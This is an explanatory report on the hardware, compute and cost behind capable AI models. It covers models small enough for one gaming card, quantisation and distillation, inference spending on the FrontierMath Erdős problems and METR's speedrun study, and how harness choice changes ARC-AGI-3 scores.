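Anyone with a gaming card can download a smaller, already trained model and run it, though nobody can yet train a leading model on such a card. Researchers can measure how far these smaller models are behind the best ones, and that comparison is the most direct evidence of how much hardware a capable system needs to run.

### Models that fit on one card

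In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best downloadable models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any size. It first calculated how large a model each card could hold. It assumed 4-bit storage, which in practice takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, and set aside 6.6 GiB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB.) An RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB, so it can hold about 27 billion parameters:

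13.6 (parameters) + 6.6 (context) + 2.0 (other software) = 22.2 GiB

The RTX 5090, a newer card with 32 GB of memory that cost under $2,500, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the record scores of models within these size limits and another to the record scores of all models, then measured the average gap between the lines in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
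|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two models' answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarises this as a lag of 6 to 12 months. It warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The table fits this warning, since the lag is longest on LM Arena, which has no answer key. But small models were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by 125 Elo points a year compared with 80.

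The memory calculation only suits short answers. Some reasoning models wrote 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take 15 GiB of memory by Epoch AI's method. The RTX 4090 would then have room for about 11 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 for about 25 billion. Newer designs need less memory, and the one described in the earlier section on memory would use about 4 GB for the same context. Most of the scores come from versions that companies host, probably at higher precision than 4 bits, so a model running on someone's own card may score slightly lower.

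### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, had no update of this comparison by late November 2026, but the nearest equivalents suggest that the lag stayed in roughly the same range. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index in April, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. Google released Gemma 4 almost eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 scores even higher at its high setting, so Gemma 4 was at least that far behind the frontier.

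The lag is slightly longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests in the way Ho, Denain and colleagues did. Epoch AI gives a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from February 2026 a score of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 reached 147.3 ten months earlier. The confidence interval for the Qwen model's score is about 10 points wide, so the lag could be several months longer or shorter.

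A result from August suggests a much shorter lag. In his blog post *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the model was only one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 had come out only two months before, when it ranked third among all available models on the index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. By this one score, a model of GLM-5.2's class could run on one RTX 5090 far sooner than the roughly 18 months that Osman (2026) had forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*.

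The score may exaggerate how close the small model is. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index so that laboratories can't train on most of the test. But small models have also improved on the company's separate Progress Index. In Artificial Analysis's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 and Gemma 4 31B scores 254. K2 Horizon 7B, a newer model with only 7 billion parameters, scores 263. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up less than 4 GB and fit on a cheap gaming card.

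### Open, small and cheap

An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose parameters anyone can download. It can be any size. A small model needs little memory, but its developer may keep it private, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.4 Nano. A cheap model costs little to use, but it can be very large. For example, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than twice the size of GLM-5.2, but processing 100 million tokens with it cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

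The best open models are closer to the frontier than the best models that fit on one graphics card. Epoch AI found that they lagged it by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for 2023 to October 2025. The true gap may be larger, because leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

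Other measures give similar lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a 4.4-month lag in the length of tasks that models can complete. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The leading open models change every few weeks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash highest, followed by GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small. Mistral's recent Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The table estimates what three large open models from 2026 and two smaller ones need, assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter and leaving out memory for context. Each server in it has eight 80 GB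 H100 chips, like the computer Karpathy rented for about $24 an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | One gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 63 GB | A laptop with unusually large memory |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 407 GB | One server |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 540 GB | One server |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 918 GB | Two servers |

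Consumer hardware can include more than gaming cards. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. GLM-5.2 would fit, and because it uses only 40 billion parameters per token, the computer's bandwidth of 819 GB/s would allow up to 38 tokens a second. A wealthy individual can therefore already run a model that was a few months behind the frontier when it came out. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows that using fewer parameters per token also helps on a MacBook. An ordinary model with 70 billion parameters produced 8 to 12 tokens a second. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, produced 40 to 60 and scored more than twice as high on the Artificial Analysis index.

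### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces them with numbers that have fewer possible values. In a simple 4-bit version, a program takes 64 parameters at a time and finds the largest, for example 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, here from −8 to 7, so the program divides 0.7 by 7 to get a step of 0.1. It stores a parameter of 0.234 as 2, which is converted back to 0.2 when the model runs. The program also stores a 16-bit step for each group, which brings the total to 4.25 bits, or 0.53 bytes, per parameter, close to Epoch AI's figure.

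If one parameter in the group is 7.0, the step has to be 1.0, and the program rounds 0.234 down to zero. Better methods reduce the loss of accuracy by handling unusually large values separately, or by adjusting the remaining parameters to compensate for each rounding error.

With good methods, the measured accuracy losses are small. Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 tests on Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024). One 8-bit format had no measurable loss. Another lost 1 to 3 percent, and storing the parameters in 4 bits lost about as much. Below 4 bits, losses usually grow quickly.

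Quantisation may harm small models more than these averages suggest. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that it does more harm when a model has trained on more text per parameter, probably because each parameter then stores more information. Developers train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Reasoning tests can also miss the loss of factual knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li found at 4 bits. Developers can avoid much of the problem by preparing the model for 4-bit storage during training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face points out that the copy on a laptop then has the same parameters as the version companies host and test.

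### Learning from a larger model

Distillation reduces the number of parameters rather than the size of each one. Developers give a large "teacher" model many problems and record its answers, often including its reasoning. They remove answers that are wrong or badly written, then train a smaller "student" model to predict the remaining answers token by token. If they have the teacher's probabilities, they can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigned to each possible token, which provides more information than the chosen token alone.

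DeepSeek measured the result in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. For comparison, it trained another copy of the Alibaba model without a teacher model, using a long run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table shows the percentages of correct answers on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and on GPQA-Diamond.

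| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The student scored 7 to 9 percentage points below a teacher 21 times its size, but did much better than the model that had to find its own solutions. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a similar comparison using a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and brought the model to 67.6 percent on AIME, while learning from a larger model took 1,800 GPU hours and brought it to 74.4 percent.

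These results support the view that small models are good partly because someone trained large ones first. But six weeks after DeepSeek released its distilled model, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it had improved mainly with more reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, QwQ-32B scores 48 on the Artificial Analysis index and DeepSeek's model scores 41, though DeepSeek's is slightly ahead on GPQA-Diamond. Some of the benefit of learning from a larger model may therefore have been that it saved time and compute. QwQ-32B isn't conclusive evidence of this, since its earlier training may have included text from larger models.

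This history doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run an expert-level system. If a 27-billion-parameter model can do a task, a machine that can hold and run that model is enough. The model's existence is much weaker evidence of how small a machine could have created it. A large model might be necessary to discover good solutions, or it might only speed up the discovery.

An individual can already almost carry out the last stage of training. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8e20 FLOP, or 110 days on an RTX 4090 at full speed. The card doesn't have enough memory to train the whole model, so its owner could train only a small set of added parameters. Pre-training the 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example took about 3,500 times as much compute. Once a company publishes a large model, anyone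 who can rent a server can use it as a teacher.

To find out what large models contribute, researchers would have to train a strong small model without any text from larger ones. This gets harder every year because language models now write so much of the web's text.

### Where small models fall short

Small models are clearly worse at recalling facts. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B had matched GPT-5 on the overall index, but on this test they scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both the low and the medium setting. A larger Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored −30. These results fit Li's finding that better software has done little to help models of a fixed size recall obscure facts.

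The evidence on long tasks is more mixed. On Artificial Analysis' tests of work with software tools, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at its medium setting by 55 to 46. But Qwen wrote 98 million tokens to complete the whole index, while Gemma 4 31B wrote 39 million. At the 67 tokens a second in the worked example, one gaming card would need 17 days to generate Qwen's tokens and about a week to generate Gemma's. Running many questions in parallel would be faster, but it wouldn't speed up a single long task. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5 27B wrote a quarter as many tokens and scored five points lower.

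A programmer who commented on the forum post *How far behind are open models* has access to both Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, and sometimes prefers Qwen, the small model. It automates a lot of boring work but requires close supervision, which helps the programmer keep understanding the code. Someone who wanted to leave a model working alone on a project for a day would see that need for supervision as a defect.

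The ability to solve unfamiliar problems is the hardest to test, because the problems in a public test soon become familiar. *How far behind are open models* compares results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't simply download. It measures how many months after a closed model first passed a given score an open model passed it too. The best open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Some of the difference might come from faults at the companies that host open models for private testing. These figures are for the best open models of any size, so models that fit on one graphics card are probably further behind.

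The post's comments include an example from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each have a new rule. In a US government test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 46 percent of the puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent, although the two models came out within days of each other.

### Two large open models on cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI published tests of how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

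The institute also tested models on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. It matched a newer closed model until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI can't tell whether the models stall because they don't know how to do a particular step or because they can't keep a long plan going.

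Overall, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. The tests also don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

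When the best models are improving quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the two governments' institutes later found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the American leaders. The difference may matter less in ordinary programming. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic most of its revenue. These open models all need a server or something close to it, so the results do not show what a gaming card can do.

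### A network with 7 million parameters

*Less is More* (2025), by Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which tests the more radical idea that a better design can almost entirely replace size. The model has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as R1.

The network reuses its only two layers many times. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the guess. It repeats this process three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds, which makes up to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layer passes. The model saves memory by doing more computation with the same parameters.

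Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately for each kind of puzzle. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and many rearranged copies of them, one version of the network solved 87 percent of very hard new ones. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to apply the same rule to another grid. For these, she used about a thousand puzzles and up to 1,000 altered copies of each. The model solved 45 percent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent in the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 16 percent and 1 percent for R1. Large models have since scored much higher, with GPT-5.5 reaching 79 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

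The comparison with R1 is uneven because the tiny model's training included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. The model also learned a separate label for each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the right label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. The model therefore can't solve a new ARC puzzle without first being trained on that puzzle's examples. R1 had to work out the rule from a description of the puzzle in its prompt, with no further training.

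The design may also matter less than it first seemed to. In 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, examined a similar earlier network with 27 million parameters and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of it. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer and training on the test puzzles' examples.

A tiny network can still be slow to train. Training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips, equivalent to roughly five months of computation on an RTX 4090. The finished model can't read a sentence or explain its answer. Its results support Drexler's expectation that small specialised systems can match large general ones on their own tasks, at least when the task has exact rules and needs almost no outside knowledge.

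Developers have begun to use repeated layers in language models too. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which Artificial Analysis places among the most capable open models for the number of parameters it uses per token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* found that repeating layers helped models combine facts but not store more of them.

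## What expert-level results cost to run

A machine with enough memory can run a model, but the computation a task takes depends on how long the model works on it. Developers can get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, having it attempt a problem many times, and checking or comparing the attempts, which is called inference scaling. The table shows how the computation grows for the 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example, at 6e10 FLOP per token.

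| Way of working | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 200 | 1.2e13 | 1 |
| One long chain of reasoning | 20,000 | 1.2e15 | 100 |
| 20 such chains | 400,000 | 2.4e16 | 2,000 |
| 20 chains, each with a 10,000-token check | 600,000 | 3.6e16 | 3,000 |

The gaming card would generate the short answer in three seconds. It would take about two and a half hours to generate everything in the last row, one token at a time.

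Longer reasoning helps because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. If a problem takes more steps than can be completed while producing one token, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them.

Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds only some of the time. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

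1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one right answer, and 45 give a 90 percent chance. Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks a necessary idea may lack it every time. The right answer also has to be recognised. A program that tests code or checks a proof can do this with little computation. Without such a program, developers can take the most common answer, but if only 5 percent of attempts are right, that answer is probably wrong.

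Generating more tokens when answering can partly make up for less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of reasoning about long documents. To reach the same score, models trained with 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP. The data are limited, and the tradeoff works only within a certain range of compute budgets.

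Running AI on hard problems can be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that records what such work costs, including failed attempts. The test consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, without internet access, and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

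Epoch AI tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The table includes all its successes.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
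|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

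*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) estimates that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, since each attempt costs up to $300 and about 3 percent succeed. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The 14 successful ones cost only about $4,600, or 2 percent of that, so most of the money went on finding out which problems the model could solve.

More attempts of the same kind might not have solved many other problems. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, and all failed. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, about nine should have succeeded.

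The test also requires the models to do more than find a proof. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, its written argument took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the argument relied on. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems would cost about $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. That is about $200 per problem, not including the work of writing up the solutions and translating them into Lean. But OpenAI chose which successes to announce, so we can't compare this figure with the $10,000 average.

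By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The 3 percent score therefore poorly predicted how many of these problems AI could soon solve with other models or budgets. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, warns more generally that a score at one fixed budget becomes less useful when results keep improving at high spending.

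### Spending on agents and on people

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing AI agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR measured this horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest described earlier.

METR first estimated what human progress costs. It interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the effort behind each past record. Recent improvements had taken about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent reduction in training time. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. If an agent achieves a speed-up of s percent after spending x dollars, its horizon is the point where:

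s = x ÷ 2,500

Six models then tried to beat the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 chips. METR reran their results to remove improvements due to lucky timing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5 percent.

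These amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people could achieve a 1 percent improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The agents made progress at first and then ran short of ideas, and the contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement doesn't achieve twice as much when its budget doubles. METR didn't test any model as new as GPT-6 Astra, which may get further.

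In most runs, only 10 to 30 percent of the money went to running the models, and the rest went to experiments on the rented chips. For research tasks like this one, the cost of running the model can be a small part of the hardware bill. METR thinks its harness encouraged waste. The two contestants it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records.

### From dollars to FLOP

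We can convert the $300 limit in the Erdős test into computation if we assume that all the money goes on renting H100 chips at $2.50 an hour, and that each chip performs 4e14 FLOP/s, about 40 percent of its top speed:

$300 ÷ $2.50 = 120 hours = 432,000 seconds

432,000 × 4e14 ≈ 1.7e20 FLOP

An RTX 4090 running at its full 8.3e13 FLOP/s would need 24 days to do that much arithmetic, but it almost certainly has far too little memory to run GPT-6 Astra.

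Chips often reach 40 percent of their top speed in training, but they may run well below that when they generate text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The gaming card, for example, reaches only about 5 percent of its top speed when it runs the 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Speed of each rented chip | FLOP for $300 | RTX 4090 at full speed | RTX 4090 at 5 percent |
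|---|---|---|---|
| 4e14 FLOP/s | 1.7e20 | 24 days | 500 days |
| 4e13 FLOP/s | 1.7e19 | 2.4 days | 50 days |

The longest time is about 200 times the shortest, even assuming that the price reflects the cost of the chips. The Erdős test gives us reason to question that assumption. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness counted spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, attempts that had stopped at $300 on the old price list had really cost $545 to $572 for the same amount of computation. They recalculated all the costs afterwards, which is why the $405 solution to problem 1 doesn't count towards the official score.

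Prices also differ by type of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's spending at Kimi K3's list prices, with the model set to low effort.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Input the system has already processed and stored | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

An output token costs about five times as much as a new input token, though the model does roughly the same arithmetic for both. The difference makes sense because a chip can process many input tokens together but has to generate output one token at a time. So two tasks with the same bill can involve very different amounts of computation.

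Competition changes prices too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Cutting the price of an existing model doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it.

A price can still give a rough upper limit on the hardware used, if the company isn't selling at a loss. The solution that cost $218 took 15 hours, or about $14.50 an hour. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that would rent about six H100s, fewer than the eight in the server Karpathy used to train nanochat. Solving an open problem that mathematicians cared about therefore probably took a small share of a data centre for less than a day, though training the model took far more.

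### Prices for the same result

The price of reaching a given test score has been falling quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens models used on tests by the lowest posted prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a fixed score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The price drop on software engineering tests looked similar, but they had only 21 data points.

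They then tried to separate the effect of better software from those of cheaper chips and stronger competition. Many companies can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The researchers divided the price trend for open models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year for software. This factor is a better guide than the total price trend to how quickly the requirements fall on a fixed machine.

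Running the best models on the same tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster, by 13-fold a year. The study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, follows the cheapest model that reaches each score on five tests. In an example from the study cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, o3 could reach a certain score on GPQA-Diamond for $0.30 a question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Under the assumptions used for the $300 budget, $0.30 buys the equivalent of 35 minutes on an RTX 4090 at full speed, and $0.0004 buys about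 three seconds.

Part of that fall may have little to do with computation. Emberson and Roodman found that prices drop by 66 percent a quarter when a level of performance is new, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Even the slower rate is nearly a fivefold fall per year. They suggest that prices drop faster early on because the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. They also warn that developers may tune models for well-known tests.

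Prices fell much more slowly in a broader index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for ability, and found that the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The August version of the paper also estimated the change in price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that estimate in November because he had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and had applied that measurement to all the earlier months. His revised estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per completed task.

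These findings are compatible. Someone who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months gets something like the steep price fall that Emberson and Roodman measured. Zhu's index covers models at all levels of ability, including many that nobody would choose on price. His data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest at some level of ability, so he can't test their result. The cheapest adequate model matters more than the average one when estimating the smallest machine that can do a task.

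### How long high costs last

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks people have paid too little attention to these costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he notes that forecasters extend the trend in how long a task AI agents can complete, but don't ask what the work costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his wider argument and replies to it.

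Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use. He also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In a chart OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

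Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that the first models to do them can be expensive. But it expects the cost of each task to fall soon afterwards, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, as smaller models learn to match larger ones, partly through distillation, and models learn to reason more briefly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If a large project costs $50,000 when an AI first completes it, a tenfold fall each year would bring the cost to $500 after two years.

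Epoch AI also questions the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. In another study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with added compute, though at a much smaller scale.

Epoch AI has the better evidence on the cost of a fixed task. Ord's concern still applies to anyone who always wants the hardest work AI can do, since *The Price of Progress* found that the best models were getting more expensive to run while old abilities got cheaper. Epoch AI admits that costs may start to fall more slowly. Models below some size may never manage long independent tasks, and small models trained on the outputs of larger ones seem more brittle than their test scores suggest.

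Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would make open-weight models somewhat less important, because anyone who downloaded one would still need the hardware to run it for long enough. If Epoch AI is right, the protection this offers might last only a year or two for any particular ability.

### After the first success

The cost of a first success is an upper limit on the task's minimum cost, which may be far lower. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 six times, and its most expensive solution cost nearly six times as much as its cheapest. Adamczewski and Bloom think these solutions contain three distinct arguments. Luck and the choice of approach can therefore change the cost severalfold, even for the same model.

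The ARC puzzles show how much a better method can save. At $2.50 an hour, training the previous section's 7-million-parameter network would cost about $720, less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent running o3 on a single task. This comparison favors the small network, as the earlier one with R1 did, but nobody could have inferred from o3's cost that such a cheap method would work at all.

The savings are most reliable when the same kind of task comes up again. Once someone has published a proof, a model can learn it or look it up and repeat it with almost no computation, but proving the next open theorem may take as long a search as before. Radiologists mostly apply known methods to new scans, so the cost of using AI for this work should fall as developers learn which model and how much reasoning are enough. Research mathematicians keep moving on to unsolved problems, where most attempts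 fail and the failed attempts also cost money.

If better software alone cuts the computation needed for a fixed task to a third each year, the 24 days of arithmetic on a gaming card would shrink to under three days in two years. The model would also have to fit in the card's memory and still be able to do the task. Researchers could test this by giving small models a fresh set of open problems each year, with the same limit on computation.

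## What tools and surrounding software add to a model

To test whether expert ability comes mainly from joining existing parts, researchers can keep a model fixed and change only its harness, the software around it. If the claim is right, the same model should do much better in a good harness. Newer models in plain harnesses also shouldn't soon overtake it, because that would mean the good harness had only given its builders a short lead.

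### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another.

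The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. As it plays, the model selects which notes to carry forward and has to rely on them. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record of the game gets too long, it replaces the record with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

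ARC Prize now publishes both scores but treats the Standard score as the comparable one, because every model runs under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared 7.8 with 99.9 instead.

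The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The table lists scores and total costs, to the nearest $1,000, for five of the six settings ARC Prize tested.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
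| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

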